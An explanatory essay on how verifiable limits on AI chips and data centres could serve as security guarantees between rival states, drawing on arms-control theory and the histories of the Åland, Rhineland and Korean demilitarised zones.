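# Verifiable physical limits on computing power as security guarantees between rival states

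## What a verifiable physical limit is

A verifiable physical limit is an agreed restriction on where things may be, how many there may be, or what their owner may do with them, and it leaves material traces that other states can check. In Korea, for example, each side pulled its forces back two kilometres from an agreed line under the 1953 armistice. The land between them became a demilitarised zone, an area where an agreement bans or restricts troops, weapons and military works. An observer on a nearby hill can see whether a battalion has moved back in.

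The newer example is still only a proposal. A government would open a data centre, a building full of the chips that train and run AI systems, to foreign inspectors. They would count the chips and leave cameras behind to show if any were removed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), states could begin such inspections immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

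Since about 2023, researchers have proposed limits of this sort on compute, meaning the computing power behind AI and the chips that supply it, mostly with the United States and China in mind. It is still unclear whether a count of chips could reassure a rival the way an empty strip of land can. The answer depends a good deal on what the limit restricts.

### Limits on place, on quantity and on use

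A limit on place fixes where things may be. The Korean strip is one, and so is the rule that AI chips must stay at declared sites in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. A breach is an object in the wrong place or missing from the right one, such as a bunker inside the zone, a gap in a rack of chips, or an undeclared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several possible signs of an undeclared data centre, including satellite and infrared images, news reports, and the records of firms that supply the many specialised parts it needs besides chips. A state can take the images itself, with satellites and sensors that need no access to the other's territory. Arms controllers call these tools national technical means. Confirming what is inside the building usually takes an on-site inspection,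 a visit by foreign or international inspectors.

A limit on quantity caps a number, such as the missiles a country may deploy or the AI chips it may own. The trace is a count, which covers only what the inspectors know about, so a cap on chips depends heavily on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes locating each chip at some starting point, for instance by watching the factories that make it, and keeping it under observation from then on.

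Limits on use are harder to verify, because switching from a permitted use to a forbidden one moves no hardware, changes no count and leaves only faint traces. An agreement may let a reactor's owner generate electricity but forbid making bomb material in it. Similarly, the draft treaty would let companies keep running existing AI services on their chips but ban them from training dangerous new systems on the same chips. The draft proposes looking for signs of a switch in the power the chips draw, the heat they give off and the traffic between them. It also suggests slowing the links between chips, which would hamper large training runs but still allow ordinary service. This helps because it turns a rule about behaviour into a rule about cables and switches, which an inspector can examine. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* that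 even tamper-proof power meters and traffic monitors cannot show what the chips are actually computing.

### Why a trace matters, and what it guarantees

A government that plans to cheat will sign the same text as one that plans to comply, so a distrustful rival learns very little from the signature. The rival can learn more from the traces of what the government does, because cheating and compliance leave different traces and the rival can inspect them itself.

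A recent agreement between the US and China shows how hard a promise is to verify when it leaves no trace. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both leaders may be sincere, but neither has offered the other a way to confirm it.

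Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and then judging that evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on it. Besides detecting breaches, the UN Scientific Advisory Board adds, verification can deter parties from cheating and lets an honest party demonstrate its honesty. The evidence has to arrive before a cheat gains the advantage that the limit was meant to deny. The time a cheat would need to gain it is called the breakout time.

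The access a state grants to prove its compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. The Board considers this problem most acute where basic facts, such as the location of chips or the amount of compute, could reveal other strategically sensitive information. For example, a rival's air force could use an inspector's list of data centres to choose targets.

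Diplomats mostly use "security guarantee" to mean a promise to defend another state, such as the mutual defence treaty the United States signed with South Korea a few months after the Korean War armistice. For limits on computing power, the term means the reassurance a state gives a rival by making its own restraint checkable. No protector backs this kind of guarantee, and it reassures the rival only to the extent that the rival can verify the restraint.

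### Compute, from the chip upwards

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical models whose behaviour comes from training. In training, a computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does better at its task. Using the trained model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which makes the case for governing AI through its hardware, describes three technical inputs to training and inference, namely data, algorithms and computing power, or compute.

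Most AI computation runs on AI accelerators, chips specialised for training and running large models. Many descend from graphics processors, which researchers began using for neural networks in earnest around 2010 to 2012. A cluster is a set of accelerators wired together to act as one machine, and a data centre is the building that houses it, with its power supply and cooling. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia model, so that a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half a chip. This is a simplification, because memory and the speed of the links between chips also affect how useful a chip is.

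The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is a total in FLOP, and the speed of a chip is a rate in FLOP per second. The two are connected by a simple product:

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is the total compute of the run, $N$ the number of chips, $s$ the top speed of each, $u$ the fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice, and $t$ the time it lasts. A run on 20,000 chips of about the H100's speed, roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, uses about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A single chip at the same efficiency would need nearly 5,000 years to do as much, and 200 chips, few enough to fit in one room, would need about 25. Finishing such a run within months therefore requires thousands of chips.

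The same product explains a choice that negotiators must make for every proposed limit. A compute threshold is an agreed amount of compute above which a state must declare its activity or submit to monitoring, or above which the agreement bans the activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that negotiators could define the threshold as a total in FLOP or as a speed in FLOP per second. A threshold on speed depends on $N$ and $s$, which an inspector can check by counting the chips and looking up their specifications. A threshold on the total also depends on $u$ and $t$, which describe how the chips have been used. A cap on speed is therefore in effect a limit on quantity, while a cap on the size of training runs is a limit on use, which leaves fainter traces. Negotiators would also have to settle which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU*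 tracks only AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also support a violation.

### Why large training runs have been visible

Developers have bought vast amounts of compute because using more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have measured this relationship in scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together. The curves are a less reliable guide to when a model will acquire a particular skill.

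According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, growing by a factor of some 350 million. Over the same period, the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which amounts to a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over the 13 years. The remaining factor of several million must have come mainly from higher spending, which went into ever larger clusters.

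Large clusters are easy to notice. Sastry and colleagues cite one that Amazon's cloud business announced, with 20,000 H100 chips. A server holding eight of those chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers draw about 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. Chips that train a model together must also exchange results constantly, and long distances slow them down, so developers have tended to put them in one building. That building can cover several football fields and may cost billions of dollars, and its owner has to obtain permits and a large allocation of power. Sastry and colleagues quote an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023. These figures date from early 2024 or before, and the largest AI sites have grown since.

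Chip production also depends on very few companies. According to the same account, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. An inspector could therefore start counting chips as they leave the factory.

A chip sits in one place, and while one user runs it at full capacity, nobody else can use it. The other ingredients of AI lack these properties. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to one, the RSA encryption method. A trained model is a file that a thief can steal and run elsewhere.

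A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, far too few to notice from orbit. A limit has the best chance of being checkable earlier, during a large training run, when the developer's physical footprint is largest and there is no finished model to copy. But estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that Sastry and colleagues collected put inference, the running of trained models, at 80% to 90% of AI computing work, so an inspector looking for a forbidden training run would have to find it among a great deal of legitimate activity in similar buildings.

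The footprint could also shrink. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold would allow more capability each year, and some specialised systems have achieved impressive results with far less compute than the leading general ones. A state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no case of an AI supercomputer hidden underground when they wrote. Decentralised training, which spreads one run over many smaller clusters, is probably the more serious worry, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* already reports its growing success. An agreement would also change the incentives. Developers build large clusters in the open today because nothing forbids it, whereas a government running a covert project, a hidden AI programme on undeclared chips, would have a strong reason to scatter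 its clusters. The fact that large training has been easy to see so far is therefore weaker evidence about a world with limits than about one without them.

### Why the question is live, and two kinds of objection

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing the most advanced AI development and coordinating with China on safety. But he called an outright stop infeasible and undesirable, and he wanted to keep US export controls on chips. Senior Chinese AI figures rejected the call to slow down but still saw room for the two countries to cooperate on safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic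 & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

Objections to limits on compute are roughly of two kinds. A security-based objection is that a limit would leave the state less safe, and better checks, reciprocity or compensation could in principle answer it. A principle-based objection is that a limit is wrong in itself, as a breach of sovereignty, equality or liberty, even if it leaves the state just as safe.

Jake Sullivan, national security advisor to President Biden, described something close to a security-based objection when he told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". The distinction between security and sovereignty objections is a working one that the technical literature does not draw cleanly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board treats both fears for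 the security of a state's systems and resentment of intrusion into its domestic affairs as part of the transparency-security trade-off. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves frictions over sovereignty out of its analysis. Real objections will often mix the two, since a government that refuses inspectors in the name of sovereignty may also have secrets to protect. One rough way to separate them is to ask whether the government would still refuse an inspection that leaked nothing and bound both sides equally.

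## Theory: when a limit reassures a rival

### Why a promise is not enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rivals could both do better by agreeing on terms close to the likely result instead of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. Suppose, for example, that two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker (40 minus 10). Any split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would.

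Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on such a split. They may lack information, because each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has an incentive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon finds a third explanation, that some disputed things cannot be divided, less persuasive because states can usually offer something else in compensation.

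A commitment problem arises if, for example, the weaker state is arming and will have a 90% chance of winning a war in five years. War will then be worth 80 to it, so it will accept nothing less than 80, whatever it promises today. The stronger state can expect 50 from fighting now and at most 20 from a settlement in five years, so it may well attack, even though both states would prefer to keep today's split for good. Fearon attributes preventive wars to this inability to commit, not simply to the growth of a rival's power.

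A checkable limit on arms can reassure a rival by preventing a shift in power, or at least by revealing it early. But the limit is also a promise that one side may later want to break, so how much it reassures the other side depends heavily on what would happen to them if it were broken.

### How much it costs to be cheated

Even states that want peace may not trust each other enough to disarm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, where catching the stag represents mutual disarmament. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will chase the rabbit first.

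States face a problem that the hunters don't, called the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but Germany could see that the same ships could seize its colonies and cut off its trade.

According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. States that can survive being cheated have what he calls "a margin of time and error", so they can wait to see what a rival does and arm later if they must. States without that margin have to react to the first ambiguous sign. Americans disagreed about how large their own margin was when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought it was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the United States, while supporters thought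 a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Bunkers protect a border but cannot invade anyone, so a neighbour has little reason to fear them. Defensive and offensive uses of compute are probably harder to tell apart, because a cluster that trains a system to find and repair software flaws looks much like one that trains a system to exploit them.

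A state with peaceful aims may want to prove them. The political scientist Andrew Kydd is known for work on costly signals of reassurance, which are gestures that a trustworthy state can bear to make but a state planning to exploit its rival cannot. For example, a state that scraps weapons useful only for attack loses little if it never meant to attack. Opening a site to inspectors looks like a similar signal, since the visit should do little harm to an honest state but ruin one that is cheating.

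However, inspections can also harm a state that is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the example of Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, and he feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. So refusing to admit inspectors is a weaker sign of cheating than it seems, at least where they could learn something else of value.

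### Time to detect and time to respond

Jervis's margin of time can be written as a condition. A limit reassures a rival only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{breakout}}$$

where $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time the rival needs to discover a violation, $t_{\text{respond}}$ the time it needs to do something effective about it, and $t_{\text{breakout}}$ the cheat's breakout time. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI can learn from arms control, applies the same reasoning to training runs. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, he points out, they have learned something but have received no warning.

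Here is an example with invented numbers. A state that breaks a limit on compute needs 12 months to train a system that would give it a serious advantage. Its rival needs 6 months to respond, perhaps by restarting its own training. The rival must therefore discover the violation within about 6 months. If its monitoring has a 25% chance of exposing the violation in any given month, the chance of discovering it in time is

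$$1 - 0.75^{6} \approx 82\%$$

If better algorithms cut the breakout time to 8 months, the rival has only 2 months to notice, and its chance of doing so falls to 44%. To get back to 82%, it would need monitoring with a 58% chance of exposing the violation each month, which probably means far more intrusive inspections. It could also keep chips and staff ready so that it can respond faster. If this cut its response time to 3 months, it would have 5 months to notice and a 76% chance of noticing in time, without any extra access.

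The breakout time also depends on what the limit restricts. A state that breaks a cap on the number of chips must first make or smuggle more and find somewhere to run them, while a state that breaks a rule on how it uses its existing chips can start the same day. Breakout times were very long under the naval treaties between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman note that a large warship took years to build, mostly in the open, so the great powers could rely on spies and newspapers to catch a violation and did without inspections.

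### How much transparency a deal needs, and how much it can survive

When spies and newspapers don't reveal enough, one state has to let the other monitor it. Coe and Vaynman modeled that choice mathematically. In the basic version, one state can arm in secret, while a rival watches it and can respond with an arms race or a war. The two can instead make a deal in which the first state gives up arming in exchange for better terms on whatever they dispute. The first state also decides whether to allow monitoring. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold if both states can arm.

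With slightly simplified notation, the threat of detection deters cheating if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance that the rival detects a round of secret arming, $\lambda$ is the chance that the round succeeds, $k$ is its cost, and $\delta$ is a number below 1 that discounts future payoffs. $S$ is the value the deal creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war. $W$ is what a cheating state can expect from a conflict once it has armed, and $V$ is what it can expect after its rival catches and punishes it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating ends that reward, either because the rival detects the arming or because the new weapons become obvious.

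The formula sets a lower bound on transparency. The faster a state can arm, and the more it would gain by arming, the more closely its rival has to watch. There is also an upper bound, because inspectors may learn so much about the other state's weaknesses that their own government would rather attack or out-arm it than keep the deal. That government cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns, so the inspecting state has a commitment problem too. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if the lower bound is no higher than the upper one.

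A much simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how the gap can close. Let $d$ be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. A state that cheats gains $G$ if it isn't caught and loses 60 if it is. Cheating isn't worthwhile if $60d \ge (1-d)G$, or $d \ge G/(G+60)$. The inspecting state would lose 21 by breaking the deal if it had learned no secrets. Inspections that catch every cheat would reveal secrets worth $R$ to it in a conflict, and less thorough ones would reveal proportionally less. It keeps the deal as long as $dR \le 21$, or $d \le 21/R$.

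| Case | Gain from cheating ($G$) | Secrets at risk ($R$) | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 40% | 70% | Yes |
| Cheating pays more | 240 | 30 | 80% | 70% | No |
| Inspectors see more secrets | 40 | 70 | 40% | 30% | No |

A cluster of AI chips could have both problems. A state might gain a great deal by cheating, and the same building might hold military work and a company's most valuable trade secrets.

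Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, even if one state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, they reason, the slower state would be no more exposed under the deal than without it, and both would save the cost of the race. This is compatible with the timing condition, which concerns when a state can relax. The model concerns when a deal is better than no deal, which may be true even if the state still has plenty to fear.

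In the model, monitoring never raises a false alarm, and everyone learns at once when secret arming has succeeded, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. These assumptions may not suit AI. A government with a secret lead in AI might prefer to keep that lead hidden and extend it.

As evidence, Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In all three they find negotiations that failed because the necessary inspections would have exposed too much. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This suggests that the problem is common, but it may not have caused all of that arming, since some of the negotiations succeeded and there were other obstacles.

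### Missile silos, biotechnology and compute

The two bounds depend partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, and they rate technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets from what they see when integration is high.

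Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and compared the results with the record of arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a deal. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Deals rely on outside monitoring or restricted inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Deals need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" where deals almost always fail. Examples: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons |

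Missiles in silos are about as favourable a case as there is. In 1964, when the superpowers tried to freeze their missile forces, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections to tell them apart, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the superpowers were putting missiles in hardened silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known pads, and they agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this agreement to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but they also point to the growing physical differences between the two kinds of rocket, which an American intelligence estimate emphasised in 1971. If they are right, states can sometimes make a technology easier to limit by changing how they build and deploy it.

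Biotechnology is close to the opposite extreme. As Daley notes, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no standing system of inspections. Daley also attributes this absence partly to politics, including disputes over export controls and research on defences against biological weapons.

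Compute is harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their data because a chip is only a component of a weapon, though they expected most of the technologies they left out to fall in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside and to spread through so many systems that states will refuse to let inspectors examine it. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of who may have them, but admit that this allows a response only after the damage is done.

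Their pessimism applies much more to limits on how chips are used than to limits on how many there are. Inspectors enforcing a cap on all advanced AI chips wouldn't need to know which chips were doing military work, because every chip would count. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned motor vehicles altogether instead of trying to tell army trucks from civilian ones. A ban would have been easier to verify, but the civilian economy would have lost its vehicles. A strict cap on chips would likewise sacrifice some civilian AI. Integration would also remain a problem, because even to count chips, inspectors would have to enter buildings full of other people's work. A cap would plausibly put compute in the same group as warships, where states have reached agreements but have been careful about what inspectors could see, while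 a rule about what chips may compute would leave it close to biotechnology.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

So far the two bounds have stayed fixed while the states negotiate. Daley argues that in AI they will change, because each attempt to solve one verification problem can worsen another. He imagines a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a compute threshold and let monitors observe it.

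The monitored state worries about what its rival could infer from the data. Simple compliance reports might, over time, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. The monitored state therefore shares less, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Better analysis may restore some of that certainty, but it also reveals more secrets from the data still shared, so the monitored state becomes even more cautious while its rival asks for more access. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the lower bound (the access the rival needs) rises as the upper bound (the access the monitored state will allow) falls. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

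Domestic politics can add to the pressure. Daley reads Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification as showing that technical ability alone never determines whether verification is "adequate". Scientists can estimate the chance of catching a violation, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, as they did in 1963 when Moscow offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. If the chance of catching a violation is 82%, as in the earlier example, people who oppose the treaty for other reasons can point to the remaining 18% and demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of espionage.

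Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. In their view, hawks can block a treaty only because the other side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them, and it refuses because such inspections would expose too much. This argument is persuasive when the hawks' demands have a limit, but less so for the opponents Daley has in mind, who raise their demands whenever the other side meets them.

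Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to tell monitors whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and to let that state check what they collected, kept and passed on. In a Cold War precedent described by Coe and Vaynman, the United States devised a factory-gate sensor during negotiations for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both superpowers came to see inspections as much less dangerous and signed the treaty.

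For compute, both sides would also have to trust the filter. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same monitoring device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then cheat using only a hidden flaw in its own processor, but both would still have to trust the device's casing.

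Daley doesn't claim that filtering solves the problem. Recent research has reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but protecting a whole treaty against a hostile intelligence service is much harder. Filters also can't control what a rival learns from its own satellites and spies. Daley also wants the two sides to test possible evasions together before they negotiate, using methods agreed in advance, so that opponents find it harder to invent new technical doubts at the last minute. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it.

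### A lead that is decisive and lasting

All of this assumes that both states want some kind of deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, in general, enforcement matters only once both sides are open to an agreement, at least in principle. Daley thinks rivals might exchange warnings about large training runs if neither expects a small lead to last, because each would then gain more by avoiding surprises than by hiding its work. But if the leading state believes its lead will become decisive and permanent, a warning only helps the other side catch up. The leader would then have no reason to accept monitoring, however well it worked, even though its rival would welcome it.

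Coe and Vaynman's model seems to contradict this, since it allows a deal even over a decisive weapon if monitoring is leak-free. But in the model, the rival pays the stronger state to hold back for as long as the deal lasts. A leader that expects permanent dominance would demand nearly as much as dominance is worth. It would also have to believe that the laggard would keep paying after the lead had disappeared, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

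The laggard's position may be more dangerous. Like the stronger state in the example at the start of this section, it can fight now or accept a much worse settlement later. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues on these grounds that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use a formal model to find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. They also find that revealing each side's capabilities can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the rivals turn out to be close or far apart. Monitoring that shows a close race could therefore tempt both states to take more risks, unless the agreement also restrains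 them.

Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) mention widely read essays in which even a small early lead gives one country a decisive advantage, but they list as an open question whether compute will become a decisive resource for national power. Whether governments accept a treaty depends more on what they believe than on which view is correct. A government that expects its rival to catch up within a year has good reason to accept a limit, but it may refuse if its advisers persuade it that the next training run will settle the contest for good.

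## Case histories and statistics: demilitarised zones

A demilitarised zone reassures a rival mainly by putting distance between two armies. An attacker must first cross ground that should be empty, which takes time and is hard to hide, so the defender gets some of the warning that the timing condition requires. The political scientist Dan Lindley adds that distance makes accidental clashes rarer, and that outside monitors may notice a build-up early enough for the defender to prepare. Negotiators still propose such zones, most recently for eastern Ukraine. Some zones have lasted for generations and others have ended in a day, and the difference has rarely depended on how closely they were monitored.

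### The Åland Islands

Åland is a group of islands between Sweden and Finland. Russia took them from Sweden in 1809 and later began building a large fortress there, Bomarsund. nordics.info's *The Legal Basis of Åland's Demilitarization and Neutralization* repeats a phrase attributed to Napoleon, that the islands had become a loaded pistol pointed at Sweden's heart. British and French forces bombarded the unfinished fortress during the Crimean War. In the peace settlement of 1856, Britain and France made Russia promise not to fortify the islands or keep any military or naval base on them. Nobody inspected the islands afterwards, but this mattered little, because a fortress takes years to build and can be seen from passing ships.

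During the First World War, Russia broke its promise not to fortify the Åland Islands. It fortified them against Germany, and Britain and France, the only other parties to the convention, allowed this because they were now Russia's allies. Sweden had the most to fear from the new guns, but it had no treaty right to object because it had never been a party.

Finland became independent in 1917, and in 1921 the League of Nations awarded it the Åland Islands, which Sweden also claimed. Ten states, including Finland and Sweden, then signed a new convention so that the islands would "never become a source of danger from the military point of view", according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1922). The convention bars troops and bases from the islands, with small exceptions, and makes them neutral in wartime. It also allows Finland to defend them against a sudden attack,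 as The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison* points out. That title overstates the record, since Russia kept troops there in the First World War and Finland sent troops during the Winter War with the Soviet Union in 1939–40. According to *Demilitarisation of Åland*, none of the convention's signatories protested at the Finnish deployment.

The Soviet Union had never joined that convention. After the Winter War it made Finland demilitarise the islands again and obtained the right to keep a diplomatic office there to watch for violations. The Åland Islands Peace Institute notes that the 1947 peace treaty confirmed the islands' demilitarised status, and that this status did not change when Finland joined NATO in 2023.

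The demilitarisation of Åland has been restored after every war, probably because it requires Finland to give up little and suits all its neighbours. Only about 25,000 people lived on the islands when Hannikainen reviewed their legal position in *The Continued Validity of the Demilitarised and Neutralised Status* (1994), and Finland may still reinforce them in an emergency. A state gives up much more when a demilitarised zone covers one of its main industrial regions.

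### The Rhineland

German armies had invaded France in 1870 and 1914, and the French government feared a third invasion. In February 1919 it asked its allies to fix Germany's western border at the Rhine and to station an Allied force at the main crossings. The request appears in *Locarno* (1936), a collection of documents with a foreword by Joachim von Ribbentrop, one of Hitler's ambassadors. France settled for a demilitarised zone and promises from Britain and the United States to help if Germany attacked. The US Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one lapsed as a result.

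The zone covered all German land west of the Rhine and a strip about 30 miles (50 kilometres) deep on the eastern side. The newspaper summary *The Rhineland* explained in 1936 that the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to dismantle its fortifications there and banned for ever any permanent works for mobilising an army. The treaty also barred German troops from the zone. Allied soldiers occupied parts of the region until 1930, so for the first decade they could see whether Germany was complying. After they left, no inspectors remained in the zone.

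The zone made France safer partly by leaving Germany exposed. A French army could march in without meeting any fortifications, and in 1923 French and Belgian troops did occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, to enforce reparations payments. Germans therefore disliked the zone for security reasons. They also thought it unfair that the zone lay entirely on German soil, while France could fortify its side of the border, and built the Maginot Line there. The second complaint had some success abroad. In December 1932, Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights in armaments, within a system that kept every country secure.

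Germany had also accepted the zone voluntarily. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, it confirmed the border and the zone, and Britain and Italy guaranteed them. According to *The Rhineland Crisis (1936)*, Germany did so to ease its entry into the League of Nations and regain the status of a great power. Hitler promised in May 1935 to respect the zone.

Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936. He cited a new pact between France and the Soviet Union to justify abandoning the Locarno treaty, and claimed to be acting on "the fundamental right of a nation to secure its frontiers". At the same time, he offered to create a new demilitarised zone on both sides of the border. His other offers included a 25-year non-aggression pact, an air pact and a return to the League of Nations (U.S. Naval Institute, 1955). He ended his speech by assuring listeners that Germany had regained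 "her equality and honor" and was ready to live in peace.

Hitler's offer of a zone on both sides made his objection look principled, since the limit would have bound France equally. But such a zone would have forced France to abandon the Maginot Line, so there was little risk that France would accept. Many Germans sincerely resented the unequal treatment, and Hitler exploited their resentment. Negotiators can learn from this that an unequal limit gives a government that wants to break it a respectable reason for doing so.

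The inequality also weakened the response. Many people in Britain thought that Germany was only moving soldiers around its own country. The next day, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, advised his colleagues to discourage France from military action. French commanders thought they could not act without a large and expensive mobilisation. Everyone knew about the violation within hours, so better monitoring would not have helped. France needed forces that could move within days, and a guarantor willing to support them. Germany then fortified its western border, which made it harder for France to threaten an invasion on behalf of its allies in eastern Europe.

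### Korea

The Korean armistice of July 1953 created a demilitarised strip and banned both sides from bringing additional weapons into Korea. The strip still exists, but the weapons ban had collapsed by 1957.

South Korea and the United States feared another invasion like the one of June 1950, while North Korea feared an attack backed by American air power. The rules for the Korean demilitarised zone are simple enough for a patrol to check. The *Armistice Agreement*, published by United States Forces Korea, limits each side to 1,000 people in the zone at a time for civil administration and relief. Only civil police may carry arms there without special permission. A Military Armistice Commission, made up of officers from both sides, could send joint observer teams anywhere in the zone.

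Neither side has kept these rules well. Both built armed guard posts inside the strip, and between 1974 and 1990 South Korea found four tunnels the North had dug beneath it. North Korea stopped taking part in the armistice commission in the 1990s, so the remaining monitoring is largely one-sided. In September 2018, the two Koreas agreed to dismantle several guard posts, set up no-fly zones and halt military drills near the border (Sokolsky 2018). North Korea abandoned that agreement in November 2023 and began to restore its posts, and South Korea fully suspended it in June 2024.

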